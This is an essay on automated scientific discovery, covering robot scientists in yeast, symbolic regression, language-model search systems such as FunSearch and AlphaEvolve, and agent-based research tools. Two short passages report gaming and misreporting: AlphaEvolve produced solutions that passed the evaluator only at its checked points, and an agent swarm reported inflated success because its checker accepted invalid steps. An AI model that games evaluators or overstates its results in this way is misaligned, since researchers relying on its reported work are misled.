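A yeast cell makes most of what it needs through chains of chemical reactions. Each reaction depends on an enzyme, and the cell makes each enzyme from the instructions in one or more genes. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in 2005 nobody knew what roughly 30 per cent of them did. Biologists can obtain strains that each lack a single gene. If losing the gene breaks a chain, the strain will not grow on a basic medium, but it will grow if given a substance that the chain normally makes after the broken step.

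Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, gives the example of a yeast strain without the gene YPR060C. The strain does not grow on the basic medium, even with added chorismate, but it grows when given prephenate. Yeast converts chorismate to prephenate, then makes the amino acids phenylalanine and tyrosine from prephenate along separate branches. The break in the pathway must therefore lie between chorismate and prephenate. Adding phenylpyruvate, which is further along the phenylalanine branch, does not restore growth because the cell still has no tyrosine.

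The robot's knowledge of these chains was a logic program in which substances are points and enzymes are the links between them. If there is a path from the substances in a strain's medium to the three amino acids at the ends of the chains, the program deduces that the strain will grow. Abduction works backward from an observation to a possible explanation. King and colleagues illustrate it with the rule that if a cell grows, it can make tryptophan. When a cell does not grow, the program hypothesizes that it cannot make tryptophan. This would be a fallacy as a deduction, since the cell may have failed to grow for some other reason, so the robot has to test the hypothesis. Every hypothesis the robot tests is that a certain gene encodes the enzyme for a certain reaction.

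### Choosing the next experiment

In the group's first test, published in 2004, the robot had to rediscover which genes make the enzymes in the chains of reactions that lead to phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan. Biologists already knew the answer, but the group hid it from the program. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot could test eight strains with nine substances, added singly or in pairs, for a total of 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the robot was allowed five rounds, or ten days.

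The substances also differed greatly in price, from 10 units for the cheapest to 9,375 for the most expensive. The program therefore estimated, for each experiment *t*, what it would cost in total to reach the right hypothesis if it ran *t* next:

cost of *t* + *p* × *C* × *J*<sub>growth</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *C* × *J*<sub>no growth</sub>

Here *p* is the probability that the strain will grow, and *C* is the average cost of the remaining experiments. *J* measures the uncertainty that would remain after each result, and is roughly the number of further yes-or-no experiments needed. The formula is a shortcut, because computing the best sequence of experiments takes too long.

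Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and the remaining experiments cost £20 on average. Experiment A costs £20, and two of the hypotheses predict growth while the other two predict none. Either result leaves two hypotheses, which one more experiment can separate, so the estimated total cost is £20 + £20 = £40. Experiment B costs only £10, but all four hypotheses predict growth, so it would rule none of them out. Separating them would still take two more experiments, which brings the estimate to £10 + 2 × £20 = £50, so the program chooses A.

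*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task, and Craven quotes the finding that the best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach a given accuracy.

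The robot found nothing new. King and colleagues had adjusted the model of the chains to fit both existing knowledge and their own growth experiments, so the correct answer was certain to be among the hypotheses the program could express. Even so, for five of the eight strains the robot could at best narrow the answer to between two and four enzymes, because the laboratory lacked the substances needed to tell them apart.

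### Adam's twenty hypotheses

To look for something unknown, the group built a larger machine, Adam, which the manufacturer delivered at the end of 2005. Adam had a freezer of yeast strains, incubators and three robot arms, and could start about 1,000 experiments a day. Its model of yeast now covered about 1,200 genes and 800 substances. Adam's task was to find the genes for *orphan enzymes*. Biologists believed yeast had these enzymes, because the reactions they catalyze took place in it, but did not know which genes encoded them.

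The purely logical way of forming hypotheses was too slow for a model of this size. The *Supporting Online Material* to the group's 2009 report describes its replacement, which works as follows:

1. Adam finds a reaction in its model that has no known gene, and checks that the cell would grow differently without it.
2. It searches a database for genes that encode the same kind of enzyme in other organisms.
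3. It looks for the yeast genes whose sequences most resemble those genes.
4. It proposes that each of these yeast genes encodes the orphan enzyme.

One orphan enzyme helps make the amino acid lysine. Researchers had studied it since the 1950s, partly as a possible target for antibiotics against fungi. Adam's database held one gene for it, from the rat. Three yeast genes resembled the rat gene, so Adam proposed all three as candidates. To test each one, it grew the strain lacking that gene, and normal yeast, with and without added substances. It chose these from the substances in its stock that were within two reactions of the enzyme. It repeated each combination 24 times and checked whether the added substance affected the two strains' growth differently. The group demonstrated full cycles of experiments, each chosen using the results of the last, by having Adam repeat the 2004 rediscovery.

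Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Six already had good support in the scientific literature, and Adam had classed those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. Another fell short of statistical significance, and one was probably wrong. That leaves 12 new conclusions, which *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports as confirmed with high confidence. For ten of the 12, random differences in growth would produce so clear a result less than 1 time in 100.

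A difference in growth is only indirect evidence that a gene codes for a particular enzyme, so the researchers purified the proteins from the three lysine genes and tested by hand whether they catalysed the reaction. All three did, but a database already listed one of the genes as coding for this enzyme. The manual experiments therefore support two of the 12 new conclusions, and the other ten rest on Adam's growth curves.

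The growth curves could be misleading. Adam concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 substances that should have affected the strain differently did so, one of Adam's strongest statistical results. But good evidence already showed that the gene helps to regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth. Adam could not consider that explanation because its model did not include regulation. Abduction is prone to this kind of mistake, since a cell can grow oddly for a reason outside the program's hypothesis space. By contrast, one of the two new lysine genes had the weakest statistics of the 12 conclusions, but it passed the test by hand.

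Adam therefore produced new conjectures, and at least two of them seem to be true. Its makers had fixed the model, the form of every hypothesis and the assumption that genes with similar sequences do similar jobs. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped to build the model, designed the basic format of the experiments, and worked out afterwards why people had missed these genes. The main reason seems to be that 14 of the 20 genes have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome that can partly do the same work, so removing one gene has only a small effect.

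Adam's makers raised the objection that these discoveries were implicit in how they had set up the problem. They conceded that the knowledge was modest but denied that it was trivial, which seems right. Once they had chosen the model and the database, a rule determined which genes Adam would propose, but nobody knew which proposals would survive testing. This counts against the no-procedure claim, though only for hypotheses of a single form.

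### Eve and the yeast experiments of 2026

King's second robot, Eve, was built to search for drugs. Laboratories usually do this by testing each chemical in a large collection against a target. Eve tests some of the chemicals, learns a rule that relates a compound's structure to its effect, and uses the rule to choose which to test next. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* reports one confirmed finding, that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*, the parasite's version of the enzyme that trimethoprim blocks in bacteria. The finding was new, but Eve could choose only among the compounds and targets its makers had given it.

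*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) surveyed methods that choose experiments on biological networks. It found only two cases in which anyone had run the recommended experiments and learned something new about the organism. The methods were usually tested on simulations or on data from earlier experiments.

Adam's direct successor is Genesis, which was still under construction when Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues described it in *Genesis* (2024). It has 1,000 small computer-controlled vessels for growing cells, and its makers intend it to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. They want to show that a robot can investigate an area of science faster and more cheaply than people.

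The group's latest published system adds a language model. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, collected about 60,000 facts about yeast. Aleph, the learning program that makes broad rules more specific, found 735 patterns in them, such as the set of strains that tolerate lithium badly. A statistical method then linked the patterns to measured levels of amino acids in thousands of strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses that more or less of some amino acid makes yeast more or less resistant to some kind of stress. The language model designed the experiments and helped translate them into instructions for the robots, but it did not invent the hypotheses.

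The researchers evaluated nine hypotheses, including one that came out of an earlier experiment and one that they checked against existing data. The yeast's resistance changed as predicted in three cases, went the opposite way in three, and showed no clear change in the rest. One correct prediction was that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53 per cent, and each added unit of arginine cut it by a further 19 per cent beyond what the separate effects would explain. Glutamate also made yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine, as predicted, but the reasoning behind that prediction may have been wrong, because the amount of glutamate inside the cells, the supposed cause, did not clearly rise.

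A failed prediction led to the third success. When glutamate did not affect yeast's resistance to formic acid as predicted, the program searched the measurements from that experiment for substances associated with resistance. It tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock, and found that it partly protected the cells, which nobody had shown before. KEKADA had also used a surprising result, but this one came from a real experiment.

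Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limitations. That exception is large because the scope covered which facts about yeast to include, the form of every hypothesis and the kinds of experiment that were possible. People also moved some plates and data by hand and reviewed the experiments for safety. King thinks nobody yet knows how a machine can "transform its own representational language" and invent concepts its designers did not specify. Hempel thought something close to this was impossible.

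### Searching over formulas

In April 2009 *Science* printed the report on Adam directly after a paper by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University, whose program had found laws of physics in recordings of moving objects. Like BACON, their method, *symbolic regression*, looks for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Unlike ordinary regression, which only adjusts the constants in a given formula, it also searches for the formula.

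BACON built formulas one step at a time, guided by whether two columns of data rose or fell together. Symbolic regression usually keeps a large population of formulas and changes them at random, a technique called genetic programming that John Koza described in a 1992 book. The program stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for D × √D, the multiplication sign is at the top with two branches below it, one ending in D and the other leading through a root sign to a second D. Any branch of a tree is itself a formula, so the program can replace one branch with another and still have a valid formula.

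The program makes two kinds of change. In *mutation*, it replaces a branch with a random one. For example, replacing the 3 in 3 × D with √D gives √D × D. In *crossover*, it exchanges branches between two formulas. Given D + √D and 3 × D, it can swap the √D with the 3, which also produces √D × D. The program scores every new formula against the data, gives the better ones more descendants, and repeats this for many generations. Popper compared the growth of knowledge to this process of blind variation and selection.

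Accuracy alone is a bad guide, because a long enough formula can fit any table of data. Programs therefore also count the symbols in each formula and report the most accurate formula they have found at each length. Here are four candidate formulas for the three imaginary planets from which BACON.1 found Kepler's third law. The planets' distances (D) are 1, 4 and 9, and their periods (P) are 1, 8 and 27.

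| Formula for P | Symbols | Average error on three planets | Prediction for a fourth at D = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 7.3 | 16 |
| 3 × D | 3 | 2.0 | 48 |
| D × √D | 4 | 0 | 64 |
| (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5 | 11 | 0 | 69 |

The last formula is Heeffer's rival to Kepler's law. Symbolic regression selects D × √D, which is also correct for the fourth planet, because it is shorter and no less accurate. The program's inductive bias comes from this preference for short formulas and from the symbols its makers allow. If they leave out roots and fractional powers, D × √D is unavailable, and the program may well return something like the last formula.

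### Constants that mean nothing

Schmidt and Lipson wanted to find *invariants*, quantities such as energy that stay constant while everything else changes, rather than a formula that predicts one chosen column from the others. BACON's rule would be to look for a combination of the measurements that has the same value in every row. But an unrestricted search finds endless combinations that are constant for any data. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for every angle θ, so it fits a pendulum, the stock market or a list of random numbers equally well. Other combinations are almost constant, such as 100 plus a thousandth of the position. A program that rewards constancy will fill its population of candidate formulas with these, because its scoring does not favor a real invariant over them.

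Schmidt and Lipson solved this by testing how the variables change together. Suppose that a quantity *f* depends on an object's position *x* and velocity *v*. If *f* stays constant as the object moves, any change in *x* must be offset by a change in *v*. Calculus gives the ratio of the change in *x* to the change in *v* as minus the rate at which *f* changes with *v*, divided by the rate at which *f* changes with *x*. The program compares this ratio with the ratio in the recorded data.

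Suppose a weight on a spring is at position 0.600 with velocity 0.800, in suitable units, and a moment later is at position 0.608 with velocity 0.794. The change in position divided by the change in velocity is 0.008 / −0.006, or about −1.33.

| Candidate | Value at the two moments | Predicted ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin²*x* + cos²*x* | 1, 1 | None (0 divided by 0) | Rejected |
| 100 + *x*/1000 | 100.0006, 100.0006 | 0 | Rejected |
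| *x*² + 2*v*² | 1.640, 1.631 | −2.67 | Rejected |
| *x*² + *v*² | 1.000, 1.000 | −1.33 | Accepted |

The first candidate does not change with *x* or *v*, so it predicts nothing about how they vary together. The second is constant only because *x* barely affects it, and it wrongly implies that the weight stands still while its velocity changes. The last is the energy of the system, apart from a constant factor. In Popper's terms, the test removes conjectures that no motion could refute, as he had asked since 1934.

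Schmidt and Lipson applied the method to motion-tracking data from weights on springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. It found energy laws, equations of motion and geometric constraints, and they reported that it did so without prior knowledge of physics, kinematics or geometry. It found the laws of complicated systems faster when they gave it terms from the laws of simpler ones.

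All these laws were known, and the claim about prior knowledge is too strong. The kind of law the program found depended on the columns of data it received. It found geometric constraints from positions alone, energy laws when given velocities, and equations of motion when given accelerations. Someone who knew that acceleration matters had therefore done part of the work, as with BACON's tables. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer argued in a 2012 comment that the method implicitly incorporates Hamilton's equations of motion and Newton's second law, which would explain why it finds energy functions so readily. The program also returned a short list of formulas of different lengths, and a person had to recognize the important one. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged this, and expected scientists to use such programs to find interesting phenomena faster and then interpret them.

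### Adding theory to the search

Searching by random variation becomes very slow as formulas get longer. In 2020 the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published AI Feynman, which tries to break a problem into smaller ones. It uses the units of the variables to rule out impossible combinations, and tries simple polynomials and short formulas. If these fail, it trains a neural network to imitate the unknown function and looks for regularities in the network's behaviour. Suppose a force depends on the positions *x*₁ and *x*₂ of two bodies. If adding the same amount to both leaves the network's output unchanged, only the difference *x*₂ − *x*₁ matters, and the program can replace two variables with one.

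Udrescu and Tegmark tested their program, AI Feynman, on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all of them, whereas Eureqa, the program based on Schmidt and Lipson's work, found 71. On a harder set, AI Feynman found 90 per cent and Eureqa 15 per cent. But Udrescu and Tegmark had computed the data from the equations, and had given the program the right variables with their units. The tests showed how well the program could recover known equations, and produced no new law.

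Pablo Lemos and colleagues came closer to Newton's position in 2022. They trained a neural network on 30 years of recorded motions of the Sun, planets and larger moons, then used symbolic regression to express the force it had learned as a formula. This produced Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of the bodies, much as BACON.4 had assigned masses to blocks. They stated their assumptions, which included Newton's second and third laws of motion. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues had used the same combination of methods to find a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. It is one of the clearer cases of a new result from symbolic regression, although the data came from a simulated universe whose laws people had programmed, and nobody had derived the formula from a theory.

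Cristina Cornelio and colleagues tried to supply the theory in AI-Descartes (2023). Their system generates several formulas that fit the data about equally well, then uses a theorem prover to check which of them follow from a set of axioms. For Kepler's third law, the axioms say that gravity weakens with the square of the distance and must balance the centrifugal force of the orbiting planet. With a heavy Sun of mass M, this gives

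GMm/D² = 4π²mD/P², and so P² = 4π²D³/GM.

A formula that just happens to fit the data cannot be derived from the axioms, so AI-Descartes can identify a law from very few data points. This also partly answers Alai's complaint that such programs find regularities without reasons. But Kepler did not have these axioms, and his law was part of Newton's evidence for gravity. The system is better suited to scientists who already trust a theory and want to know which of its consequences describes their measurements.

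### Hiding the answer

Other systems get their background knowledge from a language model. In LLM-SR, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published in 2024, the model replaces the random mutation of formula trees, which makes the search much better informed. Given a description of the problem, the model writes the outline of a formula with blanks for the constants. An ordinary fitting program fills in the blanks and scores the result, and the best attempts so far are included in the model's next prompt.

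It also makes the usual test of such programs almost worthless. Simon's group had to worry that it might have built Kepler's law into BACON unintentionally, but a language model's training data certainly contains that law many times. Given columns labelled "charge", "distance" and "force", the model can write down Coulomb's law of electric force without using the numbers. Its success would then show that it remembers physics, and would leave open whether it could find a law that no book contains.

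Shojaee and colleagues responded in 2025 with LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems. Some are known laws rewritten in unfamiliar forms, for example by solving for a different variable, and others add invented terms to known equations. The best system they tested recovered the right formula in 31.5 per cent of cases. The tests used models from early 2025, and later ones are far stronger.

NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released in October 2025, tests language models on altered laws of physics. Gravity might weaken with the distance raised to the power 1.5 instead of 2, so that doubling the distance divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4. A model that recites the textbook law gets the wrong answer. The benchmark has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, and the model must choose its own experiments in a simulated world. The best models of the time could often find the altered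 law, but did worse as the systems became more complicated or the measurements noisier. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes hurt their performance, because they started fitting formulas before they had explored enough.

Such tests do well at preventing a model from relying on memory, but they still supply much of the framework. The benchmark's makers decide which quantities matter, and an altered law still resembles the original. A model can start from the textbook law and try small changes, which is much less than Newton had to do. Because the laws are invented, finding one is of no interest to science, even though the law is new to the model.

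*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tests the choice of experiments more directly. In November 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, had to find an invented equation with three inputs. The output rises and levels off with the first input, falls smoothly with the second, and does not depend on the third. The equation also has a narrow peak that covers 7 per cent of the second input's range and lies outside the starting data. In each of 12 rounds, a model could propose up to three equations and choose two new points to measure. It had no code or calculator, and a separate program fitted the constants.

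Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved seven of 32 trials and GPT-6.1-Sol solved none, mostly because they often failed to measure in the region containing the peak. Points chosen at random would have landed there in 82 per cent of trials, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured there in 19 of the 32 and GPT-6.1-Sol in one. Cang attributes this to two principles that are each sensible alone. The ranking of equations penalized extra constants, so without a measurement inside the peak, an equation with no peak always ranked above one with a peak. The models, GPT-6.1-Sol especially, then measured where their leading equations disagreed, but these were all smooth curves that agreed in the peak region and differed slightly elsewhere.

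Adam's predecessor chose experiments on the same principle in 2004. Its formula gives no value to an experiment, like experiment B, for which every hypothesis predicts the same result. That is correct if the true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the makers had ensured that it was. When it is not, an experiment that nobody expects to be informative may be the only way to discover that it is missing. A rule that repeatedly measured the middle of the widest gap, without fitting any equation, reached the peak in all 32 trials, although its user had to know which input to vary.

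Models found the equation much more easily once they had detected the peak. Cang ran 32 further trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5, bringing its total to 64. It solved all ten trials in which it measured at least three different positions inside the peak, but only one of the 22 in which it measured one or two.

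## Language models that propose hypotheses, 2023 to 2026

In the yeast system that Brunnsåker and colleagues built, a learning program found the patterns behind the hypotheses, and the language model only planned the experiments. Other systems since 2023 have used language models to propose the hypotheses. Chemists gave DENDRAL its rules, and GOLEM's makers chose the properties it could combine, but nobody wrote rules that take a language model from a question to a hypothesis.

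### From text to hypothesis

A language model is a program that computes, for any passage of text, how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, it predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) The calculation depends on billions of numbers, which engineers set by training the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. At each point in the text, the training program has the model predict the next word, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that makes the actual next word more probable. Developers now filter the text first, because smaller collections of better text can produce better models, as *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) reports. Later stages of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

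Suppose a biologist asks a language model why a yeast strain that lacks a certain gene grows only when given lysine. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Most answers will give the usual explanation, that the gene codes for an enzyme that helps make lysine. Because the choice is random, a few may propose something else, such as that the gene switches on other genes that code for such enzymes, or that it helps carry a raw material to the right part of the cell. Adam could not have proposed the first of these alternatives, because its model of yeast did not include gene regulation. After a thousand runs, the biologist has a thousand answers, many nearly identical, and needs a filter to pick out the few worth testing.

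Every step except the random choice of words follows fixed rules, and computers usually imitate that choice with a formula that also follows fixed rules, so the whole process is an algorithm. But the engineers' rules cover only how to adjust the model's numbers and how to draw words. Whatever the model has learned about explaining things is spread across those numbers, and nobody can read it off as a list.

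DENDRAL's developers had seen little hope for a program that wrote its hypotheses as English sentences, because there are far too many possible sentences to search. A language model largely removes that obstacle by giving nonsense a very low probability. But it also gives higher probability to text that resembles its training data, so most of its built-in framework comes from what people have already written.

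### Programs that write better programs

The simplest way to filter a model's guesses is to give it only problems where a computer can score every answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which works this way. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of equal-length strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2 in which no three strings add up to all zeros. The strings are added digit by digit, dropping multiples of three. The strings 00, 11 and 22 cannot be in a cap set together, because each column adds up to 3, which counts as 0. The strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no cap set of two-digit strings is larger.

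Nobody knows the largest cap set for strings of eight digits. There are 6,561 such strings, far too many for a computer to try every combination. The researchers wrote an evaluator, which checks a set and counts its members, and the outline of a program that builds a set. The program adds strings one at a time in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple. The language model wrote only the rule that assigns priorities. If that rule treats all strings alike and the program takes them in counting order, the result is the set of 256 strings that contain no 2. The largest set mathematicians had found had 496 strings.

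FunSearch's prompt contains two earlier priority rules, with the lower-scoring one first, and the heading of a third for the model to complete. The program then runs the new rule, scores it and stores it, favouring short, high-scoring rules as examples for later prompts. It keeps several separate populations of rules. Every four hours it discards the worse half of the populations and restarts each discarded one from the best rule of a surviving population. After about a million attempts by the model, this produced a cap set of 512 strings, though only four of 140 runs found one that large. The result is easy to check without trusting the model, because for any two strings only one other string would complete a forbidden triple. A computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third string is never in the set.

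Symbolic regression also works by variation and selection, but a person has to design the mutations. FunSearch's model has learned from people's code what a sensible change to a program looks like. Romera-Paredes and colleagues nonetheless believe that the model uses little knowledge of the problem and mainly supplies varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

People also contributed between runs. In a related search on strings of 12 digits, the researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated the digits in four groups of three, in a highly symmetrical way. They told FunSearch to look only for sets with that kind of symmetry. The first search had raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with each added digit from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted searches raised it to 2.2202. The known upper bound is 2.756.

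FunSearch's other main result looks more like a conjecture, since it goes beyond the cases the program was given. The task was to pack items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rules do so only if almost no gap will remain, and otherwise usually choose a bin that will keep a more useful amount of space. On the set with the largest problems, out of four standard test sets, best fit used 4.94 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum and FunSearch's rule used 2.47 per cent more. That rule was developed using only problems the size of those in the smallest set.

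AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole programs of hundreds of lines and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. It usually wrote search programs rather than programs that build the answer directly. Each search program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so one slow request to the language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates.

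When a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced solutions that met the condition at those points and violated it elsewhere. The researchers call this a "cheating phenomenon" and had to write stricter checks.

Small hints from people who knew the answer could also make a large difference. In one problem about sets of points in a finite grid, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that were clearly larger than the smallest known. The researchers then told it how small a set was possible, without saying how to build one. It immediately did much better, and eventually came close to the known result.

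Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Both accounts are plausible, because a first evaluator is quick to write but it can take many runs to learn that it rewards the wrong thing. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method does not depend on one company's software.

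Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve is best at finding mathematical constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had had time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Agents that argue with one another

Most scientific hypotheses cannot be scored quickly and automatically. In February 2025 Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google presented the AI co-scientist, which uses a language model both to propose hypotheses and to judge them. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. One *agent*, a copy of the model with its own instructions and tools, searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A third compares them in pairs by simulating a debate between their supporters and picking a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's,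 that rises with a win and falls with a loss. Other agents combine and rewrite the leading hypotheses, which then go through the comparisons again.

The rating comes from the model itself, so the researchers checked it on difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often right. They tested its ideas on open questions in the laboratory. Working with the system, they chose existing drugs that might act against acute myeloid leukaemia, and several of them suppressed leukaemia cells. At Stanford, Gary Peltz's group asked it for new approaches to liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three kinds of protein to target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue. Most drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in later testing. In each case, experts also chose which suggestions to test, so the results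 do not show how good a typical suggestion was.

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, automated more of the research. Its system Robin (2025) looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Based on the literature, it proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments. Robin analysed the data, proposed another experiment to find out how the best drug worked, and used the results to suggest more drugs. One drug from the second round, ripasudil, made the cells clear debris much faster. Doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma. Adam had carried out the same cycle in yeast, but with a far smaller hypothesis space and a robot to run the experiments.

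The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other systems of this type, including VirSci, whose agents repeatedly criticise and refine research ideas. The agents in *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) also collected data. The researchers, most of them at the company that owns the system, chose three established psychological tests of visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The agents formed hypotheses, recruited 288 people online, analysed the results and wrote three papers. Each paper took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, excluding roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

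All three studies found little or no effect. For example, people with precise visual memories were not better at mental rotation, and people with vivid imagery were no more influenced by what they had just seen. The second result counts against the theory that imagining and seeing use the same mechanisms. Popper would have valued such a refutation, though a null result may also be the result of poor measurement. The researchers attributed the first one to tests that are poor at telling individuals apart.

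### A field and an instruction to continue

FunSearch needed an evaluator, and the co-scientist needed a goal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, September 2026) describes experiments in which the researchers supplied neither. The two Purdue University engineers gave groups of agents a topic, sometimes as broad as a whole field, along with papers, software and an instruction to make substantial, original and correct contributions without stopping. They offered no scientific ideas. Most of the agents ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

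Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers on optimization and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They had also proposed eight catalysis experiments, which nobody has carried out. Most of the claimed advances are modest, such as a sharper bound or a faster method for a special case. A few are larger, such as the disproof of a published conjecture. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same usage at pay-as-you-go prices would have cost more than $15,000 in the first four weeks.

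There has been much less outside checking. The two researchers found no major scientific error in what they had read, but they had not read most of the work. They estimate that a proper review would take one person more than seven months, at three days for each of the 53 items. The proof checker Lean has verified some of the proofs, but the researchers had not yet confirmed that the statements it checked match those in the drafts.

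In one episode, the agents built a method for producing checkable bounds on the solutions of optimization problems, and reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents then discovered that the checking program had been accepting invalid steps. Only 188 of the results were valid, and a new run raised the number to 203. The agents found the mistake without human help, but anyone who had read the notes earlier would have believed the figure of 269.

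The experiment partly answers a long-standing complaint that Simon's programs needed someone else to set their problems, because these agents chose their own. But they found them mostly in the papers they had collected, where people had already marked certain questions as open and worth answering. Choosing well from such a list takes skill, but it is easier than noticing a problem that no one has written down, as Simon did in Milwaukee. The researchers also set the general standard for progress by asking for importance and usefulness over the number of results.

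### Automating the tests

If machines produce ideas faster than people can check them, one remedy is to automate the checking. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, called POPPER, which is unrelated to Cropper and Morel's logic program of the same name. A user enters a hypothesis in plain English. One agent designs a test of something that should be true if the hypothesis is true, another checks that the test is relevant, and a third runs it on existing databases and reports a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no effect.

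The system must combine several tests without letting lucky results pile up. It converts each p-value, p, into a factor of 1/(2√p), which is large only if p is small, and multiplies the factors together. If there is no effect, the product stays below 1 on average, however many tests the system runs, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. So the system accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 10. In the paper's example the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal:

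| Round | Test | p-value | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is the gene active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do inherited differences in the gene's activity affect the pathway? | None (test failed to run) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do rare mutations in the gene affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

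The product passes 10 in the fourth round, and the system accepts the hypothesis. (The factor for the third round is the one implied by the published totals.)

On three sets of test problems, the system wrongly accepted between 8 and 10 per cent of false hypotheses, close to the intended limit of 10, and accepted about 60 per cent of true ones. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who did the same task on one of the sets made errors at similar rates, but took almost ten times as long. Without the agent that checks relevance, the system accepted between 13 and 34 per cent of false hypotheses.

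A 10 per cent limit on false positives is too loose for machine-made hypotheses if few of them are true. If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, the system would accept about 30 true ones and 95 false ones, so about three in four accepted hypotheses would be false. A laboratory can set a stricter limit, but it will then miss more of the true ones. Huang and colleagues list controlling the share of false discoveries as future work.

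Karl Popper would have had a more basic objection, which is that the system does not try to refute the hypothesis itself. It tries to refute the statement that the gene has *no* connection with interleukin-2, and once it has rejected that, it declares the hypothesis verified, a word he would not have allowed. In the first round, the test found no sign that the proteins bind to each other, and this only halved the product. The agents had chosen an effect that might accompany regulation but does not have to, so its absence refuted nothing. A test in Popper's spirit would start from a prediction that must hold if the hypothesis is true. In the system's defence, biologists constantly test hypotheses by rejecting "no effect", and vague claims that one gene regulates another make few firm predictions.

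### Blind comparisons and the question of taste

Judgments of machine ideas depend partly on who the judges are and what they know. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked 49 specialists in language technology to write research proposals and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others on the same topics. Another 79 specialists reviewed the proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale, and slightly less feasible. The program had generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted only those it ranked highest. Only about one in 20 of the 4,000 was clearly distinct from the others.

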